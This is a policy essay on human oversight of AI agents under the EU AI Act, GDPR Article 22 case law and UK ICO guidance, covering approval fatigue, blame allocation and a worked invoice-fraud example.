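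Awareness may not be enough. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment picked up some of the AI's bias even though the researchers had warned them about it.

The employer has duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, as originally adopted, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If a recruiter has 20 seconds for each application and isn't allowed to overrule the agent, the employer would find it hard to argue that it had met these duties.

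### When the rules start, and which agents they cover

Companies don't yet have to follow the rules for high-risk systems. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems with uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

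One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The law presumes that a company following the standards complies with the requirements they cover, so a good standard on oversight could define what "effectively" means in practice.

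The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the ordinary definitions cover them, and that the high-risk rules apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The list includes ranking job applicants and assessing a person's creditworthiness, but not sorting mail, paying invoices or assessing only a company's accounts.

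A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because it can do all of these tasks. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) look at how the provider presents the system. If the provider markets an agent for a wide range of work without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent choosing between job applicants.

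Taken literally, this would make many popular agents high-risk, even for customers who only use them to sort mail. That would greatly expand the overseer's role, and companies have good reason to oppose it. But the guidelines are a draft, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A customer can also make an agent high-risk. If a shop owner buys an agent for office errands and sets it up to rank job applicants, the owner may take on the duties of a provider for changing the system's purpose. Under the draft guidelines, a company also couldn't avoid the rules by dividing the job among several agents, because regulators would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

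A provider also can't escape the high-risk category by adding an approval step. The European Commission explains in the draft that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human decision. Even then, a system that profiles people remains high-risk. This rule is sensible because a provider could otherwise avoid the duty to make oversight effective by adding an approval prompt that nobody reads.

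### When a click does not count as a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Organisations that make such decisions need safeguards, which the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes as people's rights to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

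Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, so an organisation can try to avoid it by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends. Courts have had to decide when that employee's involvement is real.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' complaints against Uber and Ola Cabs, ride-hailing companies that used algorithms to help manage, fine and dismiss drivers. Uber argued that people had reviewed the algorithm's decisions. The court found that these reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and the drivers were entitled to an explanation. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), by the EU agency Eurofound, gives the same account of the ruling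 on human review.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated credit scores, but a bank decided whether to lend. Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and that the court therefore treated the score itself as the decision. The court was also concerned that applicants would otherwise lose their right to learn how the system had assessed them.

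The SCHUFA ruling could matter for agents whose recommendations people nearly always accept. The issue in that case was how much the outcome depended on the software. A high acceptance rate is better evidence of that than of how carefully the reviewer looked, which it measures poorly.

Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that Britain's version of the GDPR has allowed automated decisions more freely since 5 February 2026. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

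The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires a reviewer who can influence the decision before it takes effect and who has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Simply applying the system's result doesn't count. Helping to design the system doesn't count either, because that happens long before anyone decides about a particular person.

In the ICO's example, a tool marks job applicants green, amber or red. The hiring manager has been trained to review every score, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject each applicant. A hiring process can therefore include meaningful human review for successful applicants but not for rejected ones.

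Most of the employers the ICO contacted believed they were using such tools only to support human decisions, but the evidence it saw suggested that the tools were making decisions by themselves. This is probably the closest any regulator has come to describing approval fatigue in legal terms. Asking whether the tool or a person made the decision is a better test than asking whether a person was present, though enforcing it would require evidence of what the manager did with each application.

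Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means* summarises how the British rules apply to agents in three conditions: the system makes a decision about someone, the decision has a significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved. An agent that refuses a customer's loan could meet all three. An agent that deletes a company's database doesn't make a decision about a person in this sense, however much damage it does.

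The two EU laws also create different incentives. Under the GDPR, real human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, so a company benefits from claiming that its reviewers are really involved. Under the AI Act, having a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, so a company gains less from a token reviewer.

### Guidance written for agents

Guidance specific to agents tends to treat the human overseer as one safeguard among several. In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore. The resulting report, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out ten principles for managing agents' risks. They include human oversight, least privilege, identities that make each agent's actions traceable, auditable records, and the ability to interrupt an agent. The contributors conclude that no single party can make agents secure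 and reliable, and that developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects share responsibility.

The contributors also warn that AI companies increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, so their staff may struggle to verify that the oversight works. Article 14 was written for a person checking a system, and it is unclear how well the five abilities it lists apply to someone who mostly sees another model's verdicts.

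The European Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary. It notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it falls under the Act's rules for systemic risk, which bind the company that develops the model. Those rules may protect the user of a mail-sorting agent more than Article 14 does, since they don't depend on the user noticing a problem.

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal is about who ultimately controls the technology, so governments could all sign it and still disagree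 about whether an employee who approves 200 actions a day is in control of any of them.

### Requiring a person without checking that the job is possible

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, criticised such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), before agents were in wide use. Green argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require of them, so the policies can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable because someone appears to be guarding against its mistakes. Green wanted public bodies to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

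Experiments since then mostly support the claim about ability. Doctors, recruiters and bankers often fail to correct a faulty system, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. There is less evidence that oversight rules lead organisations to adopt worse systems, though one study found that having a human in the loop made people use automated decisions more and made those decisions less accurate.

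Mitchell and colleagues apply Green's criticism to agents, arguing that official frameworks describe what overseers must do, such as interpret outputs and approve actions, but rarely address whether anyone could do it at every decision point. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

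This criticism applies only partly to the AI Act. Article 14 treats oversight as especially important for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, so it doesn't rely on the overseer alone. Articles 14 and 26 also cover much of what overseers need, including knowledge, authority and a way to stop the system. But the Act doesn't require anyone to show that a typical overseer with a normal workload catches the system's mistakes. The unfinished standards could fix this by requiring providers to test oversight with planted errors and publish the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

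The overseer may be blamed when something goes wrong, even if nobody tested the overseer's job. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the overseer similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

Passi and Singh see this risk in how companies present agents to users. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh object that this makes users responsible for safety without ensuring that they can tell when to interrupt.

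Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act place duties on the provider and the deployer, and none on the individual recruiter or clerk, so the Act itself doesn't make the overseer take the blame for the system's failures. That risk comes more from inside the organisation, where a manager looking for a cause finds an employee's name next to the approval.

### What a named person can offer

*Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, identifies three benefits that supporters of human oversight expect from it. They think it can reduce bias and error, make someone accountable when the AI has no legal liability of its own, and bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances into a decision. The article finds that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

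As the argument from accountability holds, an AI system can't answer for a decision in court, pay compensation or lose its job. But an organisation can answer in court and pay compensation without an employee approving each action. A bank can be liable for every loan its agent refuses, whether or not an employee confirmed the refusal. Naming an individual is more useful if that person also has the power to change the system, because otherwise the organisation has only decided in advance whom to blame.

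The right to contest is a stronger reason to keep people involved, and it doesn't depend on reviewers being vigilant, which they often aren't. Suppose an agent rejects 1,000 loan applications, ten of them because it misread a payslip. A reviewer would have to find those ten among the 1,000. If applicants can appeal, some of those ten applicants will point out the error and provide their payslips. The person hearing the appeal will then know where to look and have evidence that didn't come from the agent.

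However, people can contest a decision only if they know about it and can wait for an appeal. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when they are subject to certain high-risk systems, but many people who receive an unfair rejection will still never suspect a mistake. An appeal also can't recover a leaked medical record. Appeals therefore work best alongside checks before irreversible actions.

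### A clerk approves the wrong payment

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an agent to read emailed invoices and prepare payments, and a clerk approves about 200 of them a day. A fraudster copies a regular supplier's invoice and changes the account number. The agent prepares a payment of £8,000, the clerk approves it, and the wholesaler loses the money. The fraudster is mostly to blame, but the wholesaler will also want to know who should have stopped the payment.

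The laws above give little help in this case. Paying invoices isn't a high-risk use, so Article 14 would apply only if the agent counted as high-risk for another reason, such as being marketed broadly, and not before December 2027. Even then, a fine for breaking the Act would not return the £8,000. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions doesn't apply either, because paying a supplier's invoice isn't a significant decision about a person. Who bears the loss will depend on the wholesaler's contracts and national law.

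Who deserves the blame depends on what the clerk could see and do:

| What an investigation finds | Who should bear most of the blame |
|---|---|
| The prompt showed the supplier's name and the amount, but not the account number | The vendor that designed the prompt |
| The prompt warned of a new account number, and the clerk had the time and training to phone the supplier but didn't | The clerk |
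| The prompt showed the warning, but the wholesaler gave the clerk five seconds per payment | The wholesaler |
| The clerk objected, and a manager ordered the payment anyway | The manager |

More than one of these can be true, and the wholesaler may share the blame even when the clerk was careless. It could have blocked every payment to a new account until someone had confirmed the number with the supplier. If it knew of this kind of fraud and chose to rely on the clerk's attention, it accepted some of the risk.

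The wholesaler could better judge how much the clerk was to blame if it had already tested its clerks with planted errors. Suppose it had slipped 50 harmless fake invoices with changed account numbers into their normal work, and they had caught ten. Clerks would then be missing about four in five such invoices, and dismissing this clerk would do little to prevent the next loss. If they had caught 48, the wholesaler would have more reason to ask what went wrong this time, though even good clerks would sometimes miss one.

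To settle any of this, the investigator needs to know what the prompt displayed, how many other prompts the clerk had answered that day and whether the agent had flagged the new account. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to such records and have an independent person review them. If the log contained only the clerk's name and the time of approval, the clerk would look responsible in all four cases.
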